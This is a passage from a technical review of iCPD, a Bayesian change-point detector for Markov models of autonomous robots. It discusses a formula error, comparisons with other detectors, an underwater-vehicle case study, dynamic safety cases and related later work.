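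a^N × e^(−ax) × b^M × e^(−b(w − x)).

Replacing a with N/x and b with M/(w − x) turns the two exponentials into e^(−N) and e^(−M). Their product is the same for every x, so it cancels. Equation 18 in the accepted manuscript has e^(−x) where e^(−N) should be. This cannot be right, because x has a unit, so the answer would depend on whether the engineers measured time in seconds or minutes.

The size of the error depends on the change. If a sensor drops from six readings a second to five after 300 seconds and the alarm comes a minute later, the printed formula, with time in seconds, puts the most probable change point at the end of the record. If it drops from six to two, as in the vehicle experiment, both versions of the formula peak at the true time, so we can't tell from that experiment which one the program uses. The manuscript also defines N for rates as a sum of times, although equation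 8 needs a count. Both errors may be only in the text, and since Zhao and colleagues made their code public, anyone who wants to reuse the method for rates can check.

Even with the exponent corrected, the total probability becomes infinite if the record ends with an event, because the estimate of b grows without limit as x approaches that event. Allowing changes only at recorded events solves this smaller problem and again leaves a finite sum.

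### Possible comparisons

Zhao and colleagues say they did not compare iCPD with other detectors because those methods estimate single numbers. That is a good reason not to compare the new prior intervals, but it doesn't apply to the change points, which iCPD also estimates as single numbers. Zhao and colleagues could have run the 2010 method of Epifani and colleagues on the same nine sequences, since both groups measured dating error in a similar way.

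A stronger competitor was already available in Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible length of time since the last change. With each observation, that time either grows by one or resets to zero, and the algorithm updates all the probabilities exactly, averaging over the unknown parameter values. The computation per observation grows with the length of the record, but discarding very unlikely possibilities keeps the average roughly constant. The algorithm avoids sampling, the main computational burden of the 2010 method, but it needs a prior for the parameter values and an assumption about how often changes occur.

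Running iCPD many times on the kind of two-state Markov chain used in two more recent papers would show how often its dates are badly wrong. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) describes how to calculate a confidence set for the change point after an alarm, rather than a single date. In one of its experiments, a transition probability in the chain drops from 0.75 to 0.25 after 100 or 500 observations. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also analyzes a change in a two-state chain, without assuming that successive observations are independent.

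## Re-verifying the mission and updating the safety case

A corrected estimate is useful if it changes what the robot does or what its engineers can claim about it. Zhao and colleagues tried using corrected estimates this way on a Markov model of an underwater vehicle that measures a property of the sea, such as its salinity, with one or more sensors. The vehicle can change its speed and switch each sensor on or off. For every 10 metres surveyed, an active sensor must make at least 20 sufficiently accurate observations, and no sensor may use more than 120 joules. A sensor that needs more than 6 joules for each accurate observation therefore cannot meet both requirements, whatever the vehicle's speed.

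### A sensor slows down

The sensor in use takes 6 readings a second until 300 seconds into the mission and then drops to 2. The alarm comes at 358 seconds, and iCPD estimates that the change happened at 299 seconds. It also produces a new range for the rate, which contains the true value. The model checker PRISM-PSY uses this range to calculate a range for each requirement. These ranges show that the vehicle now violates the first requirement but still meets the second.

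At v metres per second the vehicle takes 10/v seconds to cover 10 metres, so a sensor with rate r takes 10r/v readings. Even if every reading is accurate, a rate of 6 a second is enough only up to 3 metres per second, and a rate of 2 only up to 1 metre per second. At an assumed speed of 2 metres per second, the fault cuts the number of readings per 10 metres from 30 to 10. The sensor takes about 120 readings between the estimated change and the alarm, which is enough to estimate the new rate at roughly 1.7 to 2.4 a second. At those rates the vehicle gets 8.5 to 12 readings per 10 metres, so it fails the requirement across the whole range.

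Without the correction, the vehicle would have kept passing the check much longer. At 358 seconds the average rate over the whole record is still 5.35 readings a second, which implies 27 readings per 10 metres. At the assumed speed the vehicle needs 4 readings a second, and the average doesn't fall below that until 600 seconds. By then it would have surveyed 600 metres with a faulty sensor, compared with 116 metres at the iCPD alarm.

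The estimated change point shows where the gap in the survey begins. Over those 116 metres the sensor takes about 116 readings, half of the 232 required. If the vehicle has logged its position, it can go back to where it was at 299 seconds and repeat 118 metres instead of all 716. The estimate here is a second early, which adds 2 metres. An estimate a few seconds late would leave part of the gap unfilled, so it would be safer to start from the earliest plausible change point than from the single estimate that Zhao and colleagues use.

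Zhao and colleagues do not show how the vehicle reconfigures itself. It could slow to 1 metre per second, where the degraded sensor would just reach 20 readings per 10 metres, but the survey would take twice as long. It could also switch to another sensor. If that sensor has been off since the start, its estimated rate comes entirely from the prior interval. Once the vehicle switches the faulty sensor off, it cannot tell whether that sensor has recovered, because it receives no more readings from it.

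### The safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers traditionally write most of it before the system starts operating. The evidence often includes reliability calculations, which no longer support the argument if a component changes and engineers don't update them.

Dynamic assurance is an attempt to keep the safety case current. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) write in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* that a robot that reconfigures itself after a failure must also produce new evidence that it can still achieve its mission goals. A self-certifying robot continually checks its own health and its ability to complete the mission, using a certification framework that people defined in advance. For the underwater vehicle, the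 evidence would show that it met the observation requirement until about 299 seconds and then violated it. The vehicle would need new evidence for the speed and sensors it chose next.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this verification should run independently of the robot's planning and control software. They cite "defence in depth", a nuclear safety principle that calls for several layers of protection so that a single error does not defeat them all. Their own work only partly separates verification from planning. In the 2018 framework, engineers can derive the top layer of the Markov chain from the planner's own model, so an error in that model could affect both the plan and the check. Independence may also become harder to achieve. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a clear trend towards using model checkers to generate robots' control policies, and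 its examples include a planning system for underwater vehicles. A robot that plans this way would need a separately built model for its safety check.

Within a safety case, iCPD provides evidence that a parameter still matches the component it describes, or an estimate of when it stopped matching. It does not show that the model has the right structure. For example, in a continuous-time Markov chain, readings arrive at random moments, with some gaps much longer than others. A real sensor that takes a reading every sixth of a second is far more regular, so a few half-second gaps in a row would be strong evidence of a fault, but a method that assumes random arrivals treats them as weak evidence.

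iCPD also assumes that the robot can observe and record every event that corresponds to a transition. The mission requirement counts only accurate observations, whereas the case study monitors how often the sensor takes readings. If marine growth made the sensor return wrong values six times a second, the rate would be unchanged and there would be no alarm. The safety case would need some other evidence of accuracy, such as a comparison with a second sensor.

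The vehicle must also stay safe during the delay before the alarm, which was 58 seconds in the case study. A survey vehicle can go back for missing data, but one working beside a pipeline may cause damage that it can't undo. By the CUSUM approximation given earlier, a detector designed for a drop from 6 to 2 readings a second would detect it in about 5 seconds, with one false alarm an hour on average. Engineers could use such a detector to make the vehicle slow down or back away, and then use iCPD to determine what had happened.

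### Failures too rare to count

A change detector needs observations from after the change, but for catastrophic failures there may be none until it is too late. The conservative estimator in the 2018 framework does not solve this problem because it assumes a constant probability of failure.

Suppose a vehicle has left an unsafe state 1,000 times without a catastrophe, and undetected damage then raises the probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per exit. There is still a 61% chance that the next 500 exits pass without one. If they do, the conservative estimate of the probability, which assumes 90% confidence that a catastrophe is impossible, falls from 4.1 to 2.7 in 100,000, although the true risk is a hundred times higher than before and no observation could reveal the change until a catastrophe occurs.

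iCPD can still help indirectly, by monitoring the more common events that lead to danger, such as running into poor visibility. If that becomes more frequent, the model checker will calculate a higher risk of catastrophe even though no catastrophe has occurred. The damage in the example would remain hidden, because it affects only the last step.

### A robot that mistakes its own state

In the earlier muddy-water example, the vehicle detects the mud and counts its transitions correctly. Zhao and colleagues also consider a vehicle whose sensors fail to detect the mud. It keeps searching for the valve panel as if the water were clear, at normal speeds that are too fast to find the panel in mud. It therefore records one uneventful search step after another, without reaching either the panel or the low-visibility state.

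Zhao and colleagues propose treating prior-data conflict in many parameters at once as a warning sign. For each of the vehicle's two search speeds, the model has one probability of finding the panel and another of entering low visibility. All four observed frequencies fall towards zero. With the transition probabilities in their simulation, the vehicle would stay in the search state for 20 steps in a row less than 1% of the time, so the conflict should appear quickly.

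However, the four conflicts are not four independent pieces of evidence, because every uneventful step lowers the frequencies of both finding the panel and entering low visibility at the speed in use. The symptom also has harmless causes, such as a panel that is further away than usual. In the simulated fiftieth mission, where nothing was wrong, the results became less certain over the first 100 steps, partly because the vehicle had not yet found the panel at one of its speeds. It did so at step 101, and the ranges narrowed. Zhao and colleagues did not simulate the undetected mud, so it is unknown how well the symptom distinguishes a vehicle that has failed to detect mud from one that has not found the panel by chance.

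Running iCPD on this record could make the model less accurate. It might correctly date when the vehicle entered the mud, but it would build new prior intervals from the wrong transitions. The corrected model would give a near-zero probability of entering low visibility while the vehicle was in it. In a safety case, simultaneous alarms should therefore count as a reason to doubt the robot's perception before the corrected parameters are accepted.

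### Later work by the same group

The 2023 framework extends the group's earlier approach to work in continuous time. The journal version appeared in *Communications Engineering* in January 2024. For regular events, which a robot sees often, the framework uses the same interval estimator as iCPD. It adds a new estimator for singular events, which the model treats as happening at most once. These include catastrophic failures and also successes, such as completing a difficult one-off task.

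For a singular event, the experts divide the possible rates into ranges and give a probability to each. The estimator considers every prior distribution consistent with those probabilities and returns the lowest and highest resulting estimates. It needs more input than the 2018 method, which could work from a single statement of confidence, but it produces a lower bound as well as an upper one.

In the framework's main example, the experts are about 88% sure that the rate of catastrophic damage during cleaning is below 1 in 100 million per unit of time. They give a 10% probability to rates between that and 1 in 10 million, and the remaining 2% to anything higher. According to the paper's formula, after a time t of cleaning without damage, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.0084/t if t is well below 10 million. Almost all of this bound comes from the 2%, so halving that probability would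 roughly halve the bound. Like the 2018 method, the estimator assumes a constant rate, so it would miss a sudden rise in the risk of catastrophe.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a simulated vehicle that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans them with a water jet where necessary. The probability of catastrophic damage must not exceed 5%, the expected energy use must not exceed the energy left in the battery, and the vehicle should clean as many chains as it can within those limits. Before the vehicle first tried to clean the third chain, all eight plans it considered met the limits. After one failed attempt, seven did, and after a second, only five did. The vehicle picked one of the five and cleaned the chain. The demonstration therefore includes the kind of reconfiguration missing from the 2020 case study. Model checking took nearly all the computing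 time, which grew exponentially with the number of chains still to visit.

The framework does not include iCPD, which Zhao and colleagues mention in one sentence, alongside the 2010 method of Epifani and colleagues, as a way to recalibrate the interval estimator if a rate changes.

### Related methods and uptake

Suilen and colleagues, whose capped version of the interval estimator was described earlier, also use the estimated ranges to choose actions. After each batch of observations, their program computes the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the current ranges. In their tests of a changing environment, the agent followed its exploration policy 80% of the time and otherwise chose among the remaining actions at random. The random choices keep producing evidence about actions that currently look poor, whereas the underwater vehicle stops getting evidence about a faulty sensor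 once it switches the sensor off. It could switch the sensor back on occasionally, but random actions are harder to accept beside a wind turbine than in a simulation. The method assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible, so neither it nor iCPD would handle a fault that created a new one. It also doesn't estimate when the change happened, so the vehicle could not use it to work out which stretch to survey again.

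Few researchers appear to have taken up iCPD. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, cite it as an example of Bayesian inference in model checking. They study systems that need several connected models. In their example of a robot that helps people dress, one model gives the probability that the robot picks up a coat within 90 seconds, and another uses that probability to plan the dressing. If the picking rate changed, the first model would have to be corrected and the second updated to match. Their framework works out which models depend on which and analyses them in the right order.

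Another project on robot-assisted dressing, described in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), follows changes in the user's behaviour by giving older observations less weight, an approach that Calinescu and colleagues had studied in 2014. This is simpler than iCPD and needs no alarm, and a robot that only has to decide what to do next may not need to know when the user's behaviour changed. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a related approach that learns Markov models for use in safety monitors. In the paper's experiments, these monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, especially those without a model.

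Gerasimou and Zhao, who both co-wrote the 2020 paper, have since worked on how to obtain good priors, a problem that paper left open. Their method in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) starts from observations of the whole system. For a fruit-picking robot, experts might know from 200 past missions that 80% succeeded and that a mission takes 4.75 seconds on average. A search program then looks for distributions of the transition probabilities that reproduce those figures.

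Robots that behave differently can have the same success rate. A rate of 80% could come from a robot that positions itself correctly 80% of the time and never misses a fruit, or from one that positions itself correctly 90% of the time, misses one fruit in five and retries after 56% of its misses. The average mission time helps to tell them apart. The method works only before deployment and does not detect changes, but its results could inform the prior intervals that determine which changes set off the iCPD alarm.
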